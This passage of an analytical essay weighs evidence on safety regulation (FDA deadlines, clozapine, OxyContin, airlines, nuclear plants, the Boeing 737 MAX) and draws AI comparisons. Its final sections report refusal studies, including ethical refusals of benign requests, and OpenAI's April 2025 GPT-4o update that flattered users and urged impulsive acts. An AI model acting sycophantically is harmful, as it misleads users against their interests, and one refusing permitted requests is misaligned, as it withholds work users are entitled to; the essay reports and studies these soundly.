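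His case is stronger for the missing active ingredients, some of which would have been valuable. By 1976, according to the Cato Institute, developing a drug cost about $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years. General inflation alone would have less than doubled the cost. Even without the law, companies would presumably have run longer and larger trials as medicine advanced, but the increase would probably have been smaller.

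### Paying for faster decisions

As Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, critics of the FDA from the 1970s to the 1990s mostly complained about how long it took to approve the drugs it eventually approved, rather than about the drugs it rejected. That kind of delay is the easiest to criticise, because it makes patients wait without keeping a bad drug away from them.

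Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency aimed to finish nine in ten reviews within six months for priority drugs, those that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and within 12 months for the rest. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to 10 months. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

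Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall, or a little under seven months, to the law. Much of the law's effect came in its first five years.

The deadlines also affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues used the records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate the chance that the agency would approve a drug still under review in each month. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the law. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

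### Were last-minute approvals less safe?

Reviewers who are short of time might miss a danger, or approve a drug at the wrong dose or with too weak a warning. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

The FDA found mistakes in the data used in Carpenter's study. Carpenter acknowledged them but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

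Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but a few wrong dates could produce it. If four of the 13 drugs belonged in the second group, the percentages would be 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the gap.

In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs and counted an approval as late if it came in the last two months before the deadline. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of drugs already available for that disease and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved late had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

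Odds ratios make differences look somewhat larger than they are. If 5% of other drugs received a new boxed warning, a ratio of 3.3 would mean that about 15% of late approvals did. The withdrawal figure is also uncertain because the FDA and manufacturers rarely withdraw a drug for safety reasons.

The critics, including FDA officials, were still not convinced. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. Using their own data and adjustments, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

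An alternative explanation is that hard cases take longer. Reviewers may debate a drug with an ambiguous safety record until the last week before the deadline, and such a drug is more likely to need a warning later, however long they spend on it. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing late approvals with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and the results pointed in the same direction.

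Nicholas Downing and colleagues also found more safety problems among drugs approved close to a deadline, as Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, and 32% had at least one safety event. Their sample overlaps in time with Carpenter's, so it is not fully independent confirmation, and drugs that were harder to review could explain this result too.

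Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, reduced this problem by studying dates that should be unrelated to how hard a drug is to judge. Reviewers across countries seem to finish pending applications before holidays. The FDA gave about 15% of its approvals in December, and regulators in Europe and Asia gave 21% of theirs, while an even spread across the year would put just over 8% in each month. American approvals also surged in the week before Thanksgiving, when other countries' approvals did not, and Asian approvals surged before the Lunar New Year.

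Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The December drugs were no more chemically novel, and companies did not seem to be timing their riskier applications for the end of the year. The evidence is stronger for Europe than for the United States, where the result has borderline statistical significance when the comparison is limited to drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

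Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For the lower figure, they multiply 77 December approvals by 1,200 reports of harm per drug and by 20%, which gives about 18,500 extra reports, and then assume that 7.6% of these are deaths. But a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the harm, and widely used drugs get more reports. The December surge in approvals is much better established than the number of deaths.

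Reviewers probably make somewhat worse decisions when they are rushed, since three teams found the same pattern and two of them studied quite different kinds of deadline. Researchers still dispute the size of the effect. Patients were not necessarily worse off under the 1992 law, because it also brought them good drugs sooner.

### What patients gained from the speed

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues compared the two effects in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They used drug sales to estimate that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, which they considered equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

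They deliberately chose assumptions that would almost certainly overstate the harm. They counted every drug submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assumed that the law had caused all of the withdrawals and that no patient had benefited from any of the drugs. Even so, the estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life.

The estimated gain is less reliable than a count of lives because it is a sum of money converted at $100,000 per year of life. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of it. The patients' share alone, $7 billion to $20 billion, converts to 70,000 to 200,000 years of life at the same rate, which still exceeds the estimated harm, though only slightly at the lower end. Like Peltzman's estimate, the estimated gain also depends on sales being a good guide to how much a drug helps people.

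The estimate of harm may not be an upper limit either, because it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale. Downing and colleagues recorded only three withdrawals, but 61 boxed warnings and 59 other safety announcements. If rushed reviewers mostly let through wrong doses and inadequate labels, most of the harm would come from drugs that stayed on sale.

Faster review still seems more likely than not to have helped patients overall, though the fees and the deadlines may have had opposite effects on safety. The fees pay for more reviewers, who can shorten the queue without spending less time on each drug, but a deadline can cut short the last discussions about a doubtful one. Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping drugs approved in a year-end rush in a "holding-tank" until reviewers can review them again in January, which would delay patients' access by a few weeks.

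### Clozapine and the compulsory blood test

A regulator can also approve a drug but make it difficult to use. Clozapine treats people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. In the trial that led to its American approval, John Kane and colleagues (1988) gave 268 such patients either clozapine or an older drug for six weeks. About 30% improved on clozapine and 4% on the older drug. The Medical Letter (2025) describes clozapine as generally considered the most effective antipsychotic for schizophrenia, and better than others at reducing the risk of suicide.

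Clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that can lead to fatal infections. So when the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required regular blood tests, a policy that became known as "no blood, no drug". In 2015 it set up a single national programme in which doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol. A pharmacy could not dispense the tablets until it had checked that the patient's blood count was on file.

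The tests seem to have saved lives. Gilbert Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) analysed the first five years of the manufacturer's registry, which covered 99,502 patients. The most dangerous form of the condition developed in 382 patients, and 12 died. Up to 149 would have died at the rates seen before testing became compulsory. On that estimate, the tests saved at most 137 lives, or about 1.4 for every 1,000 patients.

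But many people who might have benefited from clozapine never received it. T. Scott Stroup and colleagues (2014) examined records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Among patients whose history suggested that other drugs had failed, only 5.5% of new antipsychotic treatments were with clozapine. Suppose the burden of testing and reporting kept as many people off the drug as took it. If clozapine would have prevented more than 1.4 deaths, such as suicides, per 1,000 people kept off it, the requirement would have led to more deaths than it prevented.

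Nobody knows how much of the underuse was due to the blood tests. Clozapine has other serious side effects, including seizures and heart problems, and many doctors have little experience with it. Its use also varied widely between American counties under the same national rules, so local medical habits must have mattered too.

In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting people to take part in the programme (FDA, *Information on Clozapine*), and it formally ended the programme that June. After reviewing 20 years of data, the agency concluded that doctors understood the danger much better than in 1989 (FDA, 2025). It did not argue that the drug had become safer; the risk is still greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero. The FDA's outside advisers agreed that blood tests should continue, but thought compulsory reporting and training were no longer necessary. Patients and carers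 had also told them that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

The FDA still recommends the safety measure but has dropped the system that enforced it. This is sensible if most doctors will test anyway, because the paperwork then delays those doctors and protects only patients whose doctors would otherwise skip the tests. Prescription records should show fairly soon whether access improves. The effect on deaths will take longer to measure, since fatal infections were rare even in a registry of nearly 100,000 people.

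Patients who did not get clozapine usually got another antipsychotic, which was less likely to work but was legal, fairly safe and needed no registry. By contrast, when the manufacturer of a popular painkiller made the drug harder to misuse, many users switched to something far more dangerous.

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over about 12 hours. With the original tablets, people could get the whole dose at once by crushing them and snorting the powder, or by dissolving and injecting it. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with a version that was hard to crush and turned to gel in water. Patients who swallowed the tablets as directed lost little, so this safeguard was better targeted than the seat belt interlock.

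Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula studied the effects of the new tablets in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). Every state got the tablets at the same time, so the researchers compared states where OxyContin misuse had been much more common with states where it had been less common, using national surveys from 2004 to 2009. If the new tablets pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common, and only after 2010.

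They found that OxyContin misuse fell after the change and that heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths had not been rising faster in those states. Nationally, heroin deaths roughly tripled in the few years after the change, and the estimates imply that the new tablets could account for as much as 80% of the increase.

The 80% figure is the least certain, because it extends differences between states to a national total. Heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to find, and the authorities were closing clinics that sold opioid prescriptions. Either could have affected the same states more. But in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power reached a similar conclusion from the timing of heroin deaths, which began to climb in the month after the new tablets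 arrived. The growth was larger where heroin had already been easier to get. They estimated that for each opioid death the change prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

Both studies cover a period when many people were already dependent on opioids and would look for a replacement. The new tablets may have done more good among people who had not yet started misusing opioids, since someone who never learns to crush a pill may never move on to heroin. That benefit would take years to appear and be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the drug market.

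A study of OxyContin alone would have called the new tablets a success. Whether a safeguard reduces harm overall depends on how many people leave the protected product, and how dangerous their alternative is. Let *h*₀ be the yearly risk of death from the original product, *h*₁ the risk from the protected version and *h*ₛ the risk from the substitute, which is more dangerous than either. If a share *s* of users switch, the safeguard saves lives only when

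s < (h₀ − h₁)/(hₛ − h₁)

Suppose the original tablets kill 3 in every 1,000 people who misuse them each year, the new ones kill 1 and heroin kills 11. The limit is then (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or one in five. If a larger share of users switches to heroin, the safeguard causes more deaths than it prevents. If the substitute is no more dangerous than the original product, the safeguard cannot add deaths among existing users, however many switch.

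The same calculation applies when users leave a restricted AI model for a less restricted one. A safeguard is most effective when the less restricted model is much worse at the task or hard to get.

### What AI lacks by comparison

These arguments about medicines rest on records that hardly exist for AI. In most countries, a developer can release a model without asking a regulator first, so researchers have no applications, approval dates and deadlines to study to find out whether rushed releases caused more trouble. Testers may be under as much pressure before a company's launch date as drug reviewers are in December, but outsiders rarely learn which tests were cut short.

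Controlled trials would be easier for some AI risks than for others. A developer could give one group of lawyers a chatbot with a citation checker and another group the same chatbot without the checker, then count the false citations that reach a court. It could not do the same for the risk that a model helps someone start an epidemic, because such an event is too rare to appear in a trial and would harm people in both groups. The makers of clozapine could learn from a side effect that struck fewer than one patient in 200, because each case harmed one person and doctors could treat the next patient better.

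Medicine also has fairly settled ways of counting harm. Economists disagree about what the 1992 law did, but both sides can measure its effects in deaths or years of life, and the FDA collects reports of side effects for every drug on the market. AI researchers have no common unit for comparing a false refusal, a stolen database and a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone judging whether a three-month delay was worthwhile first has to decide how to weigh these against each other, so people who agree on all the facts may still reach different answers.

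An AI regulator would also have less time than the FDA. A drug's formula stays the same during review and for years afterwards, so a ten-month review can inform decades of use. Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after 99 days, about a third of the time the FDA's standard review takes. An AI regulator would need to either review models much faster or approve a developer's testing methods once and apply that approval to several models.

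## Does competition cut the safety that buyers cannot see? Airlines, aircraft and nuclear plants

Fatal accidents are too rare for airline passengers to reliably tell from a few years of records which airline is safest. Drug makers, by comparison, can find a side effect that strikes one patient in 200 by following a few thousand patients. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. On average, each had a fatal accident about once in six years. At that rate, an airline has a 61% chance of going three years without a fatal accident, and if it doubled its risk, it would still have a 37% chance.

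That helps explain why mainstream airlines rarely compete on safety. Savage argues in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that passengers would not notice if an airline were safer than average, so they would not pay more to fly with it. They would not notice a small cut in training or maintenance either, so an airline could make one without lowering its fares. Because reputation protects buyers least when failures are slow to appear, airlines are a good place to look for signs that competition reduces hidden safety margins.

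### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 a federal board controlled competition among American airlines, including their fares. Congress then let them compete on price but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rules. Critics feared that airlines would skimp on safety to pay for cheaper tickets.

The airline accident rate kept falling after deregulation. Rose (1991), in the research review *Fear of Flying?*, reports that the rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. The risk of death on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

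Flying had been getting safer for decades, though, so the fall in accident rates alone proves little. A better test is whether the fall slowed. Rose extended the 1955–77 trend forward and found that later accident rates stayed close to it. They were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from bad luck.

The causes of accidents are also evidence against the critics. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents, but the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure fell by 71%, more than the overall accident rate. A study of 42 jet engines found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after 1978, yet the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the old maintenance had probably added cost without much safety.

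New airlines are a possible exception. In 1979–86, their passengers' risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights, against 1 in 11.8 million at established airlines. But only three of the 19 new airlines had a fatal accident, and each had one, so one crash more or fewer would have changed their rate by a third. Most studies of all accidents, fatal or not, found that new airlines did no worse than established ones. Savage reports, however, that airlines which started in the early 1990s had worse records, and thinks inexperience is a more likely cause than greed.

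Safety rules also remained in force after 1978, so those years don't show how competition affects safety without them. In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Deregulation affected every airline at once, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. American nuclear power has such a group, because from the late 1990s utilities sold only about half of the country's reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. The rest stayed with utilities whose regulated prices were based on their costs.

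Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at plants that were sold and at plants that were not. Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from ten a year to five at the plants that were sold, and from ten to seven at the rest. The comparison would attribute a fall of two to the sale, because the other three would probably have happened anyway. This method assumes that, without the sales, both groups would have changed in the same way.

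She used four main measures: unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four improved at the plants that changed hands, relative to the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

The plants were also running more. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, link deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, worth about $2.5 billion a year, mainly from fewer and shorter outages. Hausman's explanation is that more hours of operation need not mean more accidents, because the same care prevents both outages and accidents.

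Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour, and shutting it down saves $10 a megawatt-hour in fuel and other costs. Each day of shutdown then costs the owner $30 on each of 24,000 megawatt-hours, or $720,000. A $5 million repair that prevents a ten-day shutdown pays for itself, because the shutdown would cost $7.2 million. A utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices has less reason to make such repairs quickly.

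Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The improvement is doubtful, but neither side found that competition had made the plants less safe on these measures.

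The measures leave out faults in emergency equipment, which are more worrying. Competition gives the owner a strong reason to replace a worn pump that shuts down the reactor, because the shutdown loses money immediately. It gives no such reason to replace a worn emergency generator, which costs the owner nothing until the plant needs it and may never be needed, unless an inspector might find the fault and close the plant.

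Hausman (2014) makes a similar point in an article about her results. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and an owner with limited liability would not pay for all the damage. She thinks the benefit of competition depends on a regulator that can shut unsafe plants, and that this benefit might disappear at a plant about to close, which has few future profits to protect.

Some separate evidence suggests that regulators' scrutiny matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors with longer licence reviews later reported fewer safety events, after allowing for many other differences. The reviews may have caught faults, or made the owners more careful.

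Regulators can also remove a safety margin without changing the legal limit. Facilities run by the US Energy Department long had to keep radiation doses well below the limit where they reasonably could. According to Mother Jones' *As Nuclear Reactors Proliferate, Trump Is Scaling Back Rules That Protect Workers* (2026), the government is dropping that requirement, and workers could receive up to five times as much radiation as they do now. Hausman did not study these facilities, but if commercial plants got the same freedom, her finding on workers' exposure might no longer hold.

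### When airlines are short of money

Average accident rates can hide what happens at firms in trouble. Rose's 1990 study therefore asked whether an airline has more accidents after a bad year. She used the previous year's profits because a crash lowers profits in the year it happens. Her model is

expected accidents = flights × e^(a − 0.969m)

where *m* is the operating margin, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax, and *a* stands for everything else, such as the length of flights and the state of technology.

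An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher than another's, a typical difference in her data, had about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. The result is significant only at the 10% level. It became stronger when she compared each airline's good years with its own bad years, so the fact that some airlines have managers who are good at both profits and safety doesn't fully explain it.

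Most of the effect came from smaller airlines. For them, a 7.6-point fall in the margin was associated with roughly 17% to 23% more accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, or that the FAA watches them more closely. Even her "small" airlines were fairly big, because she lacked data on commuter airlines and left them out.

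Reported incidents, which are hazards that did not end in an accident, fit the same pattern. Small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin. The largest airlines reported more incidents in their more profitable years. However, airlines have some choice about what to report, and careful ones may report more.

Later studies only partly agree with Rose's results. Savage describes a study of 30 American airlines between 1980 and 2002 that closely matched them. But in a study of 120 Canadian airlines, the more profitable small airlines had more accidents. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets did have worse records, so severe financial trouble may matter more than a thin profit margin.

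### What a crash costs the company

Passengers could still give airlines a reason to stay safe by avoiding any that crashed. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little sign that they did. Before deregulation, a fatal crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After deregulation, the estimated loss was about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months, and could be due to chance.

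Investors reacted mildly too. On the first trading day after a crash with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by about 1.3%, or $12 million in 1990 dollars. Researchers have inferred the value of a statistical life from what typical buyers paid for air bags, and at their lower value, 100 deaths amount to a loss of about $660 million. Insurance covers most of the direct costs, so the airline bears only a small part of the harm.

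Reputation may still matter, since one crash reveals little about an airline's safety. Rose points out that a weak reaction could mean that passengers were not paying attention, or that the threat of losing them had already kept every airline careful.

Aircraft makers face a similar mixture of penalties. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a fatal crash that raised doubts about an aircraft's structure cost its maker $21.3 million in market value on average. Much of that average probably comes from the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago in 1979. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its value in four days, and another 10% when the FAA grounded the model. When another DC-10 crashed in 1989 and the FAA did not ground the model, the company's shares moved with the market. A third of travellers avoided DC-10s for two weeks, but bookings were close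 to normal within two months.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had wanted to replace the 737, which dates from the 1960s, with a new aircraft. In 2011, after its European rival Airbus brought out the more fuel-efficient A320neo, Boeing decided to update the 737 instead. According to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), a key goal was to spare pilots simulator training for the new version, because needing it would have put Boeing at a competitive disadvantage. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

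The new engines were larger and made the aircraft less stable in some situations. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20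 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX and killed 157 people, raising the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Regulators did not ground the aircraft until after this second crash.

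Some of Boeing's decisions saved time or won sales, but others look more like engineering mistakes:

| Decision or fault | What Boeing gained | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft** | Years of development time | Commercial choice |
| **Avoiding simulator training** | Lower costs for airlines, so more sales | Commercial choice |
| **Leaving MCAS out of pilots' manuals** | A stronger case against simulator training | Mostly commercial choice |
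| **Relying on one sensor** | Little, since the second was already there | Mostly engineering error |
| **Assuming pilots would react within four seconds** | No need to redesign MCAS | Error at first |
| **An alert for sensor disagreement that often did not work** | Nothing | Engineering error |

The assumption about pilots is the hardest to classify. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to. The original assumption may have been an honest mistake, but keeping it after the test protected the schedule.

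Boeing's use of a single sensor is ambiguous evidence for a similar reason. If MCAS had compared both sensors, Boeing would have had to decide what pilots should do when the two disagreed, which might have led to more training. Managers were more clearly in a hurry. They put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. The clocks are evidence of time pressure, but we can't tell from them which mistakes it caused.

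The FAA might have caught these problems, but it had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees. Some of those employees did not alert the agency to safety issues, and FAA managers overruled their own experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsh. But Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification followed the rules. If they were right, the rules allowed an aircraft to depend on one sensor.

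The hurry proved very expensive. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and in 2025 it agreed to a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, after which a judge dismissed the case. Some of these sums overlap, but the total had reached at least $20 billion by 2026. As with the DC-10, much of the cost came from regulators grounding the aircraft.

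Even so, the gamble may have looked reasonable beforehand. Suppose simulator training would have cost Boeing $1 million on each of 5,000 aircraft, or $5 billion. A manager who cared only about money would have avoided the training if they thought doing so had less than a 25% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster.

### Which explanation fits best

Lack of money probably explains some accidents at smaller airlines, but it does not explain the MAX crashes. Boeing was not close to bankruptcy, and the aircraft was its best seller. Even among airlines, the relationship between money and safety may not be simple. According to Brigham Young University, its researcher Madsen studied 133 American airlines and found that they were safest when profits were far above or far below their target. Trimming safety a little can get an airline to its target only if it is already close.

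Madsen's finding fits Boeing better, since the company badly wanted to keep up with Airbus and was not failing. But Airbus was in the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes. Airbus was ahead and had less to gain from a shortcut, as some models of AI races would predict, though two companies are too few to test a theory.

Weak inspection lets both shortcuts and honest mistakes through, though it gives nobody a motive to cut safety. The commuter airlines and the nuclear licence reviews suggest that stricter oversight helps. But weak inspection cannot fully explain the 737 MAX crashes, because delegated certification is nearly universal in manufacturing, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes, and most aircraft approved that way do not crash.

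These problems were harder to notice because they took time to appear. Airlines flew the MAX for 17 months without a fatal accident, so Boeing's managers could believe that the design was sound. The best explanation of why the faults reached passengers seems to be that Boeing faced competitive pressure from Airbus and the FAA left too much of the oversight to Boeing. For safety failures at small airlines, a shortage of money is a more plausible explanation.

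### Why AI is harder to judge

Rose had 726 yearly airline records, a legal definition of an accident and a count of every flight, yet she could barely detect an effect. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and developers have no common definition of an accident. If competition were already reducing hidden safety margins at AI companies by a tenth, public accident records would be very unlikely to show it.

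The incentive that helped nuclear plants is also weaker for AI developers. A reactor that malfunctions stops earning money, but an AI model that helps somebody write a computer virus can keep serving other customers. Competition therefore rewards developers more for keeping their service running than for maintaining safeguards against misuse.

When price competition began, airlines and nuclear plants had also been subject to safety standards for decades, and inspectors could ground an aircraft or close a plant. AI companies are competing while governments are still deciding what to require. The reassuring results from airline deregulation in 1978 and from the nuclear plant sales are therefore weak evidence about AI.

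The MAX is a closer comparison because, like Boeing, AI developers do much of their own safety testing while trying to keep up with rivals. But investigators traced both MAX crashes to a false sensor reading and a particular piece of software, and Boeing then corrected the design. After a serious AI accident, it may be much harder to identify the decision that caused it or to tell whether longer testing would have found the fault.

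## How have buyers of AI responded to safety restrictions?

Like airline passengers, AI users are poorly placed to judge how carefully a company tested its product. But they notice refusals and usage limits, and their reactions to these are the closest equivalent to sales records for seat belts and air bags.

### How consumers vote on refusals

The website Chatbot Arena shows people two AI models' answers to the same request and asks them to choose the better one or call it a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 of these comparisons, labelling 3,500 answers by hand and then training a classifier to label the rest.

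| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal answer** | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| **Ethical warning, then an attempt at the task** | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| **Warning about the model's limits, then an attempt** | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 |
| **Refusal for lack of ability or information** | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 |
| **Refusal on ethical or safety grounds** | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 |

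Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with a normal answer from another model, while refusals for lack of ability won 13%. Neither kind of refusal gives users what they asked for, so users may particularly dislike being told that they shouldn't have asked. But models give the two kinds of refusal to different kinds of request, which could explain part of the gap.

Users were a little more forgiving of refusals when the request looked harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. Refusals won 11% of the comparisons on flagged requests and 7% on the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

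Each refusal carried a large penalty, but refusals were rare. If a model with the average refusal rate had answered the requests it refused as well as it answered the rest, its overall win rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

That may help explain how strict models can still lead the market. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to model which AI systems people choose. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but gave better answers and held larger market shares. The weaker open-source models competed well on risky requests. Requiring every model to refuse the same requests would remove that advantage and could increase proprietary companies' market share.

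Votes are an imperfect measure of what customers will pay for, since voting is free. They also reflect only the preferences of the user, not of other people the answer affects. For example, someone who wants help cheating in a game will vote for the model that gives it, whatever the other players would prefer.

How a model declines a request also seems to matter. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 480 people, found that flat refusals got the worst reactions and partial help the mildest. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people thought the response was, while the intent behind the request explained almost none. Developers could therefore make safeguards more popular by offering whatever help is safe.

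Pasch also recommends explaining refusals, because longer refusals won more often. Increasing length by one standard deviation raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 percentage points. But it raised the chance for answers in general by about 8 points, so users may simply like longer answers.

### Do refusals make people leave?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, tried to measure what users do after a refusal. Because a model's answers vary randomly, it may refuse a request in one conversation and grant an almost identical one in another. Comparing such conversations is close to running an experiment. Kireyev did this with logs from 15 models, checking whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

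Thirteen combinations of model and conversation log had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate of how a refusal affected the chance that the user would send another message. In seven of them, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The drop was largest, at 17 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It was 13 points for a version from later that year and 10 for one from January 2024.

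Simply comparing refused and answered requests can greatly exaggerate how much refusals cause users to stop chatting, because people who send risky requests tend to stop sooner whatever the model replies. For Koala-13b, an early chatbot, the gap was 21 points before Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests and 3 points after.

Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

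The estimates cover only what happened within a conversation, not whether anyone cancelled a subscription. Most of the models are now old, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, and did so so predictably that Kireyev could not find enough comparable requests that it had answered.

### The update that users liked

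Making a model too eager to please can also make it less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

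Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Three days later it began restoring the previous version.

This is fairly direct evidence that customers can prefer a less safe product, though OpenAI gave no figures for how strong the preference was. Someone who has just read an answer knows whether it was pleasant, but not whether it was good advice. If a chatbot encourages a user to quit a job in anger, the user may rate the answer highly that evening, and that rating won't reflect any regret the user feels a month later.

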